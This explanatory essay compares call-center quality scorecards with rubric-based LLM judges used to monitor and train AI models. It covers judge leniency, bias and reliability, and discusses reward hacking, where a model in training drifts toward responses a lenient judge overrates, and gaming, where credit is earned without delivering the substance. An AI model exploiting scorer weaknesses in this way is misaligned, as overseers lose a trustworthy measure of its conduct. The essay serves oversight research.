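# What decades of call-center quality scoring predict about automated AI oversight

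## How conduct is scored in call centers and in AI training

Call center staff take orders, answer questions and handle complaints by telephone for a company or public agency. Employers have long judged this work by listening to calls. Quality scoring means rating a worker's calls against a list of required behaviors, called a scorecard, with consequences for the worker. Each item carries points, which a call earns if the worker does what the item requires. Scorecards usually mix manner (a proper greeting, a courteous tone) with substance (correct information, a solved problem).

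AI developers use a similar procedure. They write a list of criteria for a good response, have a second AI model check each response against the list, and add up the points. A conduct scorer is any automated system that grades how an AI model behaves. Developers can use the grade only to monitor a model, but they also train on it, which means adjusting the model until its responses earn more points.

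An employer wants callers to be served well, and a developer wants a model to behave well, but each scores a measurable proxy for that goal. Workers adapt to the proxies that govern their pay and standing, and decades of evidence show how. That evidence might help predict what AI models will do under the same kind of grading. How much it helps depends on how similarly the two kinds of grading work.

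### From listening in to speech analytics

Call scoring began at the telephone companies. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1987), which advised Congress on technology, reported in *The Electronic Supervisor* that these companies had practiced "service observation" for more than 80 years. A supervisor or quality specialist listened in on an employee's calls and judged courtesy, accuracy and compliance with company guidelines. OTA found that most of the country's 226,000 operators and service representatives were monitored this way, and that telemarketing firms, market researchers and companies with large customer service departments had also adopted the practice.

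The California Public Utilities Commission (1984) quoted one of its earlier decisions, which for practical reasons let telephone companies keep monitoring conversations between operators and customers without a warning tone if they printed a notice in their directories. The commission reasoned that a company as large as Pacific had to hire many operators, and that no screening would keep out everyone who lacked the skill or temperament. It also reasoned that a supervisor could not judge a conversation properly after hearing only the operator's half.

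Workers objected most to not knowing when someone was listening. Older lines might click or lose volume when an observer joined, but by the 1980s most equipment was silent. OTA found one organization that made supervisors wear headsets all day so that employees could not guess when supervisors were listening. West Virginia passed a law requiring a beep in 1983 and repealed it in 1986, after AT&T threatened to build a new credit management center in another state. Some evidence suggests that operators' productivity and customers' satisfaction stayed high while the law was in force, but OTA got those figures from the operators' union, which had a stake in the issue.

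All of this depended on a human listener, and a supervisor can listen to only one call at a time. This kind of monitoring still exists. Avaya's *Detailed description of Service Observing* (2020) describes a telephone-system feature, still under the old name, that lets a supervisor join other people's calls to train them or check the quality of service.

Speech analytics software automates part of the listening by turning recorded speech into text and searching it. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), a case study for the Vienna institute Cracked Labs, reviews several thousand pages of documentation from Genesys, a US vendor that says 720,000 workers are managed on its cloud system. An employer can use the Genesys software to record and transcribe every call, then check the transcripts for required phrases, such as the prescribed greeting, and unwanted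 ones, such as "calm down" or "I just work here".

The same software can score the mood of a call. The employer assigns points to phrases: "perfect" and "thank you" count as positive, "unacceptable" and "ridiculous" as negative. The program totals the points separately for the customer and the worker, then adds the two. In one sample report that Christl reproduces, a call of 3 minutes and 24 seconds scored −30 for the customer's words and +27 for the worker's, for a total of −3, even though the worker had apparently answered an angry caller with a good deal of soothing language. Genesys concedes in its documentation that some of its example keywords are too short or too simple to use.

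In the Genesys product, a supervisor still fills in the evaluation form, with the sentiment scores and flagged passages at hand. Some other vendors sell systems that they claim can rate a worker's friendliness or empathy from tone of voice. Christl worked mainly from manuals and marketing material and says it remains unclear how employers use these functions. But the manuals do establish that a call center can now score every call without having someone listen to each one.

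### One scoring cycle

Firms have varied in how carefully they write their scorecards. At American Express in the 1980s, supervisors rated customer service calls on established criteria, and a separate quality department also listened in. Other companies that OTA looked at had no fixed criteria for how to rate a call or how often to listen. At one government agency, there were stories of supervisors who listened to particular workers almost constantly to collect enough mistakes to discipline them. A written scorecard protects workers against such treatment, which is one reason to want one even if its items are imperfect.

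Modern scorecards tend to cover similar ground from firm to firm. *Agentville*, by Colombino, Castellani and colleagues, draws on their field studies of call centers, conducted for Xerox's European research laboratory. It describes quality analysts who scored calls on policy adherence, technical ability and "soft skills". The health insurer Centene audits calls for accuracy and professional handling, according to its policy, *Member Provider Call Audit and Quality Criteria*.

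The next step is choosing which calls to score. A reporter watched this step and the later ones at a C&P Telephone office for The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers squawk as bosses monitor their telephone 'manners'* (1987). Supervisors there monitored 30 calls a month for each directory assistance operator and 60 for each new one. Centene evaluates new hires 8 to 10 times a month, on live or recorded calls, and may evaluate more often if a worker misses the quality goal. With speech analytics, managers can also pick calls that the software has flagged, but an average score from flagged calls doesn't represent the worker's calls as a whole.

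At C&P, the supervisor rated operators during live calls from a small separate room, with the operator's voice in her headset and the operator's keystrokes on her screen. On the day of the reporter's visit, the supervisor saw an operator give a caller the number of the wrong savings bank. The analysts in the Xerox studies worked from recordings and gave verbal grades such as "average" or "very good" on each category.

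Two raters can hear the same call and disagree about whether an apology was sincere enough to count, or whether the worker "confirmed" the address by reading it out or needed the caller to say it. To settle such questions, call centers hold calibration sessions, in which several raters score the same recording on their own, compare their marks item by item, and agree on how to read the items on which they differed. Sometimes they rewrite an item. The contractor manual from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, has separate sections on calibration, call recording, and minimum requirements for quality monitoring. Calibration makes raters agree with one another, but it does not ensure that they agree on the right thing.

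Employers use the finished score in very different ways. At C&P, the supervisor went over the results with the operator at the end of the same day, and a summary went into the operator's record. The score had no effect on pay, because a union contract set the wages. Centene requires each representative to keep a monthly average of at least 90%. In the call centers that Colombino and colleagues studied, quality marks and switch data both affected workers' pay, and supervisors went over the figures with each worker in weekly coaching sessions. NICE, a competitor of Genesys, sells a system that lets employers set targets and bonus amounts for chosen measures and shows workers on a screen how much they stand to earn.

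Monitoring can also lead to dismissal. In 1987 a directory assistance operator in Milwaukee recognized a caller's voice and talked with him for 20 minutes while a supervisor listened. The company fired the operator, and the union took up the case.

Most employers seem to want the score for several purposes. In a 2002 survey by ICMI and ACNielsen, summarized in Multichannel Merchant's *Chapter 7*, 77% of centers said they monitored workers to measure their performance, and 72% said they did so to find out who needed training. At least about half of the centers must therefore have monitored for both reasons.

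### Conduct scores and efficiency measures

Call centers also collect another kind of number, which doesn't require anyone to listen to calls. An automatic call distributor, the equipment that routes each incoming call to a free worker, logs when the call arrived, how many seconds the worker took to pick it up, how long it lasted and how often the caller went on hold. This log is used to calculate handle time, which is the time a worker spends talking plus the time spent on notes and other follow-up. Both kinds of number are part of electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyze how people work, but they measure very different things.

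A sample report from 1982, which OTA reprinted, lists Susannah with five calls averaging 120 seconds and Bill with four calls averaging 54 seconds. Bill looks twice as fast, but a supervisor with only this report cannot tell whether either of them gave anyone a correct answer.

Employers care about handle time because shorter calls save them money. C&P's operators needed 23 seconds on average to take a call and give out a number, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that each second off that average was worth $1.3 million to the company. The company's reviews had once given equal weight to the number of calls answered, to courtesy and accuracy, and to attendance, but by 1987 it had cut the weight for the number of calls to 20%. In the Xerox studies, workers had to keep their average handle time within limits based on the contract with the client company, while quality analysts and customer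 surveys scored how they treated callers.

A worker's review often contains both a conduct score and a handle time, so a study of how workers respond to "monitoring" may concern either or both. A clock measures the length of a call exactly, but courtesy and helpfulness need a rater, who can be mistaken or too easily satisfied. The conduct score is the closer match to AI training because AI developers also need a rater.

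### Rubrics, LLM judges and the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making it more likely to produce the outputs that earned a higher score, called the reward. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests. Much of what people ask of AI models can't be checked this way. For example, a good reply to a medical question has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and there is no answer key to compare it with.

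Developers get around this with rubrics, the AI counterpart of scorecards. A rubric is a set of written criteria for grading a model's response, each with a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets out the basic form, in which each prompt has its own list of criteria and each criterion is marked yes or no. A call center typically applies one scorecard to all calls of a type, while a rubric can list what a particular prompt requires. The lists are short. In a set of 402 prompts that *Autorubric* (2026) used for training and validation, experts had written between 4 and 9 criteria for each prompt, 7.4 on average.

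A large language model (LLM) then does the rater's work. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a procedure in which this LLM judge receives the question, the response and a single criterion, and answers true or false. The judging program repeats this for each item on the rubric. A developer can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score, an option *Rubrics as Rewards* also tried. This takes less work to set up because nobody has to tune the weights, but it produces no item-by-item record, which is what makes a rubric easy to inspect.

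AI judges disagree just as human raters do, and developers have their own version of calibration. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared five candidate judges with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models, on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. On the medical prompts, GPT-5 agreed with the panel in 92.6% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini in 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in only 61.9%. Like a lenient call-center rater, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 37.1% of its verdicts, and did the reverse in only 1.0%. The panel can also be wrong, but it matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

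Accurate judges cost more to run, so cheap, weak ones remain common. A developer can also train a judge for the purpose. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this for a research agent and found that a judge's agreement with human experts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the judge's capability. Strong judges also agreed less, with one another and with the experts, on the middle grade, "partially satisfied". The developers therefore converted every verdict to yes or no, on the principle that a response earns nothing for an item it only partially satisfies.

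The last step before training is to turn the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud and colleagues give desired criteria positive weights and undesired behaviors negative ones, and compute

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired behaviors avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

where every weight counts at its size, without the minus sign. In symbols, let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let gₖ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the response and 0 if not. Then

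R = [ Σ wₖ·gₖ over the positive weights + Σ |wₖ|·(1 − gₖ) over the negative weights ] ÷ Σ |wₖ|

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so a developer can compare prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

For example, a hypothetical scorecard for a customer-service conversation might total 100 points. Ten scripted items are worth 6 points each: greet the customer in the company's name, give your own name, verify the customer's identity, use the customer's name, express regret for the trouble, restate the problem, warn of any delay, give the privacy notice, offer further help, and say thank you. An eleventh item, "problem resolved", is worth 40. Every item could be used to score either a human agent on the phone or a chatbot.

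| What the judge credits | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight scripted items, problem resolved | 48 + 40 = 88 | 0.88 |
| All ten scripted items, problem not resolved | 60 | 0.60 |
| No scripted items, problem resolved | 40 | 0.40 |

Resolution is by far the heaviest single item, but the script items together outweigh it. An agent who follows the script perfectly without solving the problem therefore scores higher than one who solves it without following the script. Whoever wrote the list may not have intended this.

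The total also doesn't show which items were missing. There are 45 ways to leave out two of the ten scripted items, and all of them give 0.88, whether the worker forgot to say thank you or to verify who was on the line. Adding up points is still common practice, but Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticize it for this reason in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They add that fixed weights reflect how much an item should matter, not how well it distinguishes the responses being compared. They replace the sum with the kind of statistical model examiners use to estimate ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, their method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over a standard training method.

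Undesired behaviors need careful scoring because the formula gives credit for avoiding them. Suppose the developer adds "blames the customer" with a weight of −10, so that the weights now total 110. The conversation with eight scripted items and a solution earns 98/110, or 0.89, if it avoids blame, and 88/110, or 0.80, if it blames the customer. An empty reply earns 10/110, about 0.09, because it also avoids blame. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, penalizes the worst faults more severely. A confirmed violation cancels the credit for all the desired criteria and for a correct final answer. Call-center managers use the same rule, which they call an automatic fail.

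Mahmoud and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The training program compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If four replies earn 0.88, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.69. The two good replies are 0.19 above it, the polished but unhelpful one is 0.09 below, and the curt solution is 0.29 below, so training discourages the curt solution most strongly. An item that all four replies fulfil adds 0.06 to every score and to the average, so it has no effect on the outcome.

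The training program then repeats this over thousands of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts for training and went through each set five times. They gave the model only the question, not the rubric. A call-center worker can read the scorecard, argue with a supervisor about an item, and hear in a coaching session what went wrong. The model gets no such explanation, and learns about the criteria only because some ways of answering score higher than others.

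### Monitoring a model and training it

A developer can use the same conduct scorer for monitoring and for training. In monitoring, the developer runs it over conversations from a model already in use, and people read the results. They may rewrite the model's instructions, restrict what it can do or withdraw it, but the scores themselves don't change the model. In training, the developer uses every score to adjust the model.

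Developers report that they already use rubric scores to train models. The rubric judge in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* was the main source of reward in the reinforcement learning stage, and its developers built it partly to keep large-scale training within budget. *Autorubric* is primarily a framework for evaluating models, with explanations for each criterion, but its developers also used its scores as a reward. Fifty training steps cost them about $12 in judge fees, so cost is not much of an obstacle for small projects.

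Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI scored a model's responses separately for reward and for measurement. One judge supplied the reward during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided scores that the researchers used only to measure progress, so the model had no chance to adapt to the panel. Because the judge and the panel scored the same responses with the same rubrics and formula, any gap between their scores came from the difference in judges. This was a laboratory model, not a product with customers, but monitoring also needs a score that the model never learns from.

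Keeping a monitoring score out of training takes discipline because the score is convenient to train on. If a developer trains a deployed model's successor on the model's best-scored conversations, the scorer still shapes the successor, though more slowly than if the score were a direct reward. Call centers have long used both arrangements. At C&P, the score went into a file and did not affect pay, while at the centers in the Xerox studies, it helped set pay.

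## How well a score measures good service

A conduct score can mislead because the rater happened to hear unusual calls, or because the scorecard rewards the wrong things. Test designers call a score reliable if another sample of the same worker's calls, rated the same way, would give about the same result. They call it valid if workers with higher scores serve callers better.

A score can mislead because it is based on too few calls or because it measures the wrong thing, and fixing one fault doesn't fix the other. A supervisor with perfect judgment who hears one call a year from each worker will rate every call correctly, but a worker who got an easy caller may still score higher than a better colleague who got a furious one. If software instead counts how often each worker says "thank you" over a whole year of calls, the count will hardly vary from year to year, but it may have nothing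 to do with whether callers got help.

### What four calls a month can show

*The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) reports two field studies of monitored call centers, and the first gives the figures needed to work out how reliable a typical score is. It took place at a US financial services firm whose customers called mainly about trades and account status. An outside consulting firm picked calls at random and rated them on 20 items, such as opening the call appropriately, getting the right information, sounding enthusiastic and using time efficiently. Each call had one trained assessor, who gave it a summary score from 0 to 100. Over three months the assessors scored 4,207 calls handled by 248 workers, about 17 per worker.

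The average score was 82, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Bhave attributed 14% of the variance in scores, a measure of their spread, to differences between workers, 12% to differences between supervisors' teams, and 74% to differences between calls by the same worker. That 74% includes the difficulty of the call, how well the worker was performing that day and the assessor's strictness, which nobody can separate when only one assessor hears each call.

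The study's own question was whether workers do better when assessors rate them more often, and they did slightly better. Each extra day since the last assessment was associated with a score 0.04 points lower, so a worker assessed daily would score about 1.2 points higher than one assessed monthly. However, a monthly gap is much longer than most in the data, where the average was 4.35 days and most were under 10. The consulting firm also didn't set out to test different gaps, so something else may explain the difference.

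The second study surveyed 24 supervisors and 204 workers at two call centers in the US Midwest. Bhave asked the supervisors how often they used the monitoring tools on each worker, and the centers' quality departments supplied call scores. Supervisors' use of monitoring had almost no correlation with these scores (0.05). That could hide a benefit if supervisors mostly monitor their weaker staff, so Bhave made a second estimate using only the part of monitoring predicted by a supervisor's own traits, such as length of service and ease with the software. On this estimate, each step up a five-point scale of monitoring went with a call score about 3 points higher.

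That estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 5.4 points, and the method fails if, for example, long-serving supervisors are also better coaches. More monitoring was also associated with more effort beyond the job description, but not with less time-wasting. Pooled results from many studies, covered in a later section, are better evidence of how monitoring affects workers.

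The number of rated calls matters more for reliability. The quality departments in the second study rated at least four calls per worker per month, and the supervisors listened to 3.7 on average. These numbers are normal, since Bhave cites a 2005 industry estimate that three quarters of call centers monitor about four or five calls per worker per month.

Suppose a manager wants to compare workers on the same team. The 12% of variance between teams then drops out, which leaves 14% between workers and 74% between calls, or 88% in all. The share that reflects lasting differences between workers is 0.14 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.16. This is the reliability of a single call. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k calls:

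R(k) = k·r ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r]

where r is the reliability of one call. Averaging leaves the differences between workers as they were, while the call-to-call noise shrinks as k grows. For four calls, R = 4 × 0.159 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.159) = 0.636 ÷ 1.477, or about 0.43.

| Calls rated per worker | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 4 (a typical month) | 0.43 |
| 12 (a typical quarter) | 0.69 |
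| 22 | 0.81 |
| 30 (a month at C&P Telephone in 1987) | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

With a reliability of 0.43, more than half of the variance in a team's monthly averages is noise. The standard deviation of workers' true averages within a team is about 2.0 points, while a four-call average typically misses a worker's true average by about 2.3 points. Centene requires workers to keep a monthly average of at least 90%. If its calls varied this much and raters scored four a month, a worker whose true average was 91% would fall below 90% about one month in three.

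Test designers often want a reliability of at least 0.8 before using a score to compare individuals. Reaching that takes 22 calls per worker, or more than five months at four a month, and by then the worker's performance may have changed. The calculation assumes that raters pick calls at random and that all workers take calls of similar difficulty. If some workers get more of the angry callers, the scores measure individual performance less well than the calculation suggests.

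A different scorecard gives a similar result. *Development and testing of the KERNset* (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a 24-item form for rating Dutch triage nurses, who decide by telephone how urgently a patient needs care. Differences between nurses explained 19% of the differences in item scores. With that figure, the same formula gives a reliability of 0.48 for four calls, and reaching 0.8 would take 18 calls. The 19% is also based on the average of three raters per call, and few call centers have that many people rate each call.

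### How much depends on the rater

Smits and colleagues also measured how often raters agreed when they marked items on a scale from 0 to 4. Two raters from outside the nurse's organization gave the same call the same mark on 45% of items and came within one point of each other on 73%. When raters scored a call again four weeks later, they matched their own earlier marks only 55% of the time. They had rated calls for 5.5 years on average, but had only a four-hour session and some home training on this form.

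Raters agreed more on medical items (52%) than on communication items (39%). Agreement fell to 25% on whether the nurse paid attention to the caller's experience. Call-center scorecards include many items like that one, so their scores for manner are probably noisier than their scores for substance.

Using more raters makes scores more reliable, as scoring more calls does. *Am I getting an accurate picture* tested a checklist for scoring calls in which clinicians hand over a patient. The quality of the call accounted for only 40% of the variance in scores. Another 22% came from some raters being generally stricter than others, and 37% came from particular raters being strict or lenient on particular calls. Reliability was therefore 0.40 with one rater, 0.73 with four and 0.80 with six, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

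Adding raters helps only if they err in different directions. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* used 1,294 randomly chosen real calls, each rated by a single assessor because rating took so long. The assessors had thorough training and a detailed manual, and the researchers tried to mask who was speaking. A later check still found a "similar-to-me" bias, the tendency to favor people who resemble oneself. If all the assessors come from the same background, hiring more of them will not remove this bias.

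### Errors that repeat on every call

Software that scores every call nearly eliminates the sampling problem. At 1,000 calls per worker, the formula gives a reliability of 0.99. AI developers have large samples from the start, since a model can produce thousands of responses for a judge to grade. But the formula assumes that errors differ from call to call and cancel out, which isn't true of an error the scorer repeats on every call.

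On the hypothetical scorecard from the previous section, "problem resolved" was worth 40 points. Suppose the software credits that item whenever the worker says "that's all sorted for you". Ana solves 80% of her callers' problems and says the phrase on those calls only. Ben solves 60% and says it at the end of every call, out of habit. Ana should average 32 points on this item and Ben 24, but the software gives Ana 32 and Ben 40. If they do equally well on the other items, luck might put Ana ahead overall after four calls each, but after 1,000 calls Ben will almost always have the higher score.

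A scorer that is equally lenient with everyone does less harm. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured the leniency of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements, and chose which elements to include, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu often added a distractor, a sentence on the same sub-topic that did not make the required point. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model credited 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of those present.

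With these error rates, a model that meets half of its criteria would appear to meet 55%, and one that meets 90% would appear to meet 91%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 36, but the better model still scores higher. Rankings go wrong when the scorer is more lenient with one candidate than with another, as with Ben. The errors in Zhu's test were uneven, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. A model that often fell short on those five lines would therefore score higher than it should.

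A standard reliability statistic would not have exposed any of this. Zhu computed one called KR-20, which measures whether a response that earns one checklist item is likely to earn the others. It was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, Zhu moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. A developer who reports such a number as the judge's reliability is mostly describing the answers. Measuring the judge's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with known correct ones.

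### Do higher scores mean better service?

Testing validity requires a similar comparison with something outside the scorecard, most obviously caller satisfaction. In *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the call center*, Feinberg, Kim and colleagues (2000) tested which of the usual call-center measures predict satisfaction. Only two did, both weakly: the share of calls that staff closed on first contact, and abandonment (callers hanging up before anyone answers). Some of the same researchers then studied banks in *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the banking/financial services call center* (Feinberg, Hokama and colleagues, 2002), and found that neither measure predicted satisfaction there.

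*Call Center Key Performance Indicators and Customer Satisfaction* (Joia and Oliveira, 2010) pointed out that both studies took their satisfaction figures from call-center managers, who reported how satisfied they believed their customers were. Joia and Oliveira instead used a Brazilian survey that asked 6,616 telecom customers directly, at least a week after each call. They averaged the answers by day, over 145 days, and compared them with 13 operational measures. Again, only two mattered. First-contact resolution explained 9.4% of the variation in satisfaction, and the time workers spent on a case after hanging up explained another 2.2%. The total, 11.6%, is low but higher than the 5% in the first US study. More time spent after the call was associated with higher satisfaction, which is a problem for managers trying to cut handle time.

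The actual length of the conversation predicted nothing, but customers' own rating of how long the call took explained about 67% of the variation. The same customers gave both ratings in the same survey, and a pleased customer tends to rate everything higher. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that perceived speed matters most.

The phone system, not a rater, produces most of these measures. *Telephone Access Management in Primary Care* also used measures of this kind, and found that patients of US veterans' clinics rated access no higher when the clinics' call centers reported faster answers and fewer abandoned calls. So the well-known finding that call-center metrics hardly predict satisfaction is mainly about times and counts, and doesn't tell us much about courtesy, accuracy or the other things on a scorecard.

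There is less evidence on conduct scores themselves. In Bhave's first study, assessors also rated how the customer seemed to feel at the start and end of each call, on a short scale from negative to delighted. Across calls by the same worker, the score had almost no correlation with the customer's mood at the end (−0.02). After adjusting for the mood at the start, each step up in the final mood went with about one more point on the score. This is a weak positive link, and the same assessor gave both ratings. In the second study, the quality departments' scores correlated 0.42 with supervisors' ratings of the same workers, but the supervisors had seen those scores. Bhave also had no way to check whether the scores were valid.

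*What Supervisors Don't Know* makes a more direct comparison. Phelps, a consultant at the polling company Gallup, plotted supervisors' ratings of 42 workers at a bank's call center against ratings from the customers those workers had served, and concluded that the two were unrelated. The worker whom customers liked best got a rating from her supervisor that was more than one standard deviation below average. The article gives no correlation, and Gallup has an interest in selling customer surveys. With only 42 workers, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily look like no correlation.

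Noise in quality scores weakens their observed correlation with caller outcomes. If a score has reliability R, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of R, even when the study measures the outcome perfectly. Suppose a scorecard is quite good, and a worker's true average score correlates 0.5 with how well callers fare. A four-call average, with R at 0.43, would then show a correlation of only 0.5 × 0.66, or 0.33. Some scorecards may look useless only because each worker's score averages too few calls.

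Some scorecards measure the wrong thing. COPC's *Linking Quality Results to Actual Business Outcomes*, a case study from a consultancy that redesigns scorecards, describes a financial services firm whose own raters put issue resolution at 96%, while customer surveys put it at 71%. COPC changed the rule to count every unsolved problem as unsolved, even if the worker was not at fault, and its raters then put resolution at 68%. The overall quality score fell from 89% to 15%.

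This is the consultancy's own advertisement, and matching the average doesn't prove that the new score can tell good workers from bad. But the case suggests a plausible reason for the gap. The old form measured whether the worker had done everything right, which a worker can do without solving the caller's problem. The new rule measures the service better, but is arguably less fair to the worker.

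The most encouraging evidence comes from a US hotline for homeless veterans. In *Identifying Staff Behaviors and Client Outcomes of High-Performing Staff*, Tsai, Witte and colleagues (2026) picked ten workers with perfect annual ratings and ten with lower ones. Supervisors based the ratings partly on quality monitoring and did not count whether callers went on to use services. Two researchers listened to three calls from each worker without knowing which group the worker was in. They noted tact and empathy in an average of 2.0 of the three calls for the top workers and 1.2 for the others. Calls were about the same length in both groups.

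The researchers looked up the callers' medical records. Veterans who had spoken to a top-rated worker averaged 12.5 visits to health and homeless services in the 90 days after the call, up from 3.9 in the 90 days before. The other group's average went from 6.5 to 6.8. Good ratings would be a valid measure of service if they caused that difference, or even if they correlated with its cause.

There are several reasons to doubt that reading. Each group had 30 callers, so the differences in workers' behavior could be due to chance. Far more of the callers in the lower-rated group had a mental health disorder (60% against 27%), and they were already using more care. In the share of callers with any outpatient visit, both groups ended at 90% and differed only in that the top-rated workers' callers had started lower. Tsai and colleagues say that the design does not allow causal conclusions. The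 study makes it plausible that ratings contain some information about outcomes, and nobody seems to have shown more than that.

### How often LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges face the same two tests, and researchers usually begin with agreement: how often does the judge give the verdict that a person gave? The raw percentage flatters the judge because some agreement comes from luck. If two raters each pass 90% of calls at random, they will agree on 82% of them without listening to any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

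κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by guessing, and 1 when they agree on every call. In the example, two raters who agree on 85% of calls have a kappa of only 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or 0.17.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including the leading ones of April 2026, in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where human experts had compared pairs of chatbot replies, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, excluding pairs the experts called a tie. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement doesn't explain the whole drop, since 85% agreement on an even two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70. The kappas probably include the ties, so the judges may also have trouble recognizing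 when two replies are equally good.

On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer, kappas ran from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.31, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 0.88. On MT-Bench the same two models scored 0.45 and 0.49. Judges have become far better at spotting wrong answers but hardly any better at matching people's preferences, perhaps because people disagree among themselves. This suggests trusting a conduct scorer more on "gave the correct number" than on "was suitably polite", the same order as with the Dutch raters.

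Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of a judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple programs that looked only at surface form and could not assess whether a reply was right. The programs still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Much of a judge's agreement with people could therefore come from surface cues that correlate with their choices.

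Chen and colleagues propose a stricter, two-part test. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality of a response unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters the quality. Judges that did well on the first part scored 0.945 for stability and 0.319 for responsiveness. Like the software that counts "thank you", these judges give very consistent results that often don't reflect changes in quality.

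### Biases that judges share

Some of the best-known faults of LLM judges have faded. In 2023 researchers worried that judges preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 models (below 0.011), though they used only one set of instructions. Position bias, a preference for whichever reply comes first or second, persists in some models. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs, yet it favored one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within a fraction of a point of 50%. Position bias can't affect a judge that grades one response at a time against a rubric, so other errors matter more for conduct scoring.

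Leniency is the most obvious of them. Haiku credited absent elements about a hundred times as often as it rejected present ones, and the weakest medical judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison also erred toward leniency. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) found similar leniency in customer service. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and trained people scored 242 conversations in which AI voice agents handled retail and telecom requests. Both models rated the user's experience about twice as high as the people did. For telecom calls, their scores on whether the AI had achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something were roughly four to eight times the human scores. But on two safety measures for telecom calls, the human scores were three to six times higher than the models'.

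The comparison uses averages, so it can't show whether the judges and the people disagreed about the same conversations. More importantly, the two models usually erred in the same direction. A panel of judges improves on a single judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as something to measure separately. Adding GPT-5 to GPT-4.1 would not have corrected the inflated scores for user experience, just as adding a second assessor from the same background does not correct a "similar-to-me" bias.

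AI judges also react to details that should make no difference. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models score 3,000 real call-center transcripts on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker greeted the customer. They then changed something irrelevant, such as the worker's name, the formality of the wording or a note about the time of the call, and had the models score the transcripts again. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of verdicts flipped. These figures include any verdicts that would have flipped on a second scoring of the unchanged transcript, so the true effect of the details is probably somewhat smaller.

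The largest effects came from telling the judge about the worker's history, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. A human supervisor who knows that someone had a bad quarter may well make the same mistake, but a call center can give the call to a rater who doesn't know the worker. The equivalent for an AI judge is to leave the history out of its input. That seems better than explicitly instructing the judge to be fair, which Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found helped only modestly. Larger models were less affected, but the most accurate judges were not necessarily the fairest, so a developer cannot assume that an accurate judge is also fair.

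Results from one setting also transfer poorly to another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers have to check a judge in the context where they mean to use it, and rankings of Llama 3.3 70B support this: it came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The most useful check is to take a sample of responses with trustworthy labels and count, for each rubric item, how often the judge wrongly gives credit and how often it wrongly withholds it. A developer can then rewrite the worst items, as a call center does after a calibration session. But the counts may not hold outside the sample, and a model in training may drift toward the responses that the judge overrates.

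## Metric fixation: effort moves to what is counted

When workers try to raise a score, they can make service worse even if the score is perfectly accurate, because they take time and attention away from work that isn't scored.

Metric fixation is the most innocent of these changes because it involves no deceit. Workers put more effort into what the score counts and less into what it omits. For example, a worker who gives the full greeting and reads the privacy notice clearly has less time to work out why the caller's phone doesn't ring. Anyone who replays the call will find that the worker earned every point. In gaming, by contrast, the worker earns credit for an item without delivering what it was meant to secure, for example by reading the notice too fast for callers to follow while the software still detects the words. A better rater can catch gaming but not metric fixation, which shows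 up only in something the scorecard leaves out, such as whether the phone rings the next day.

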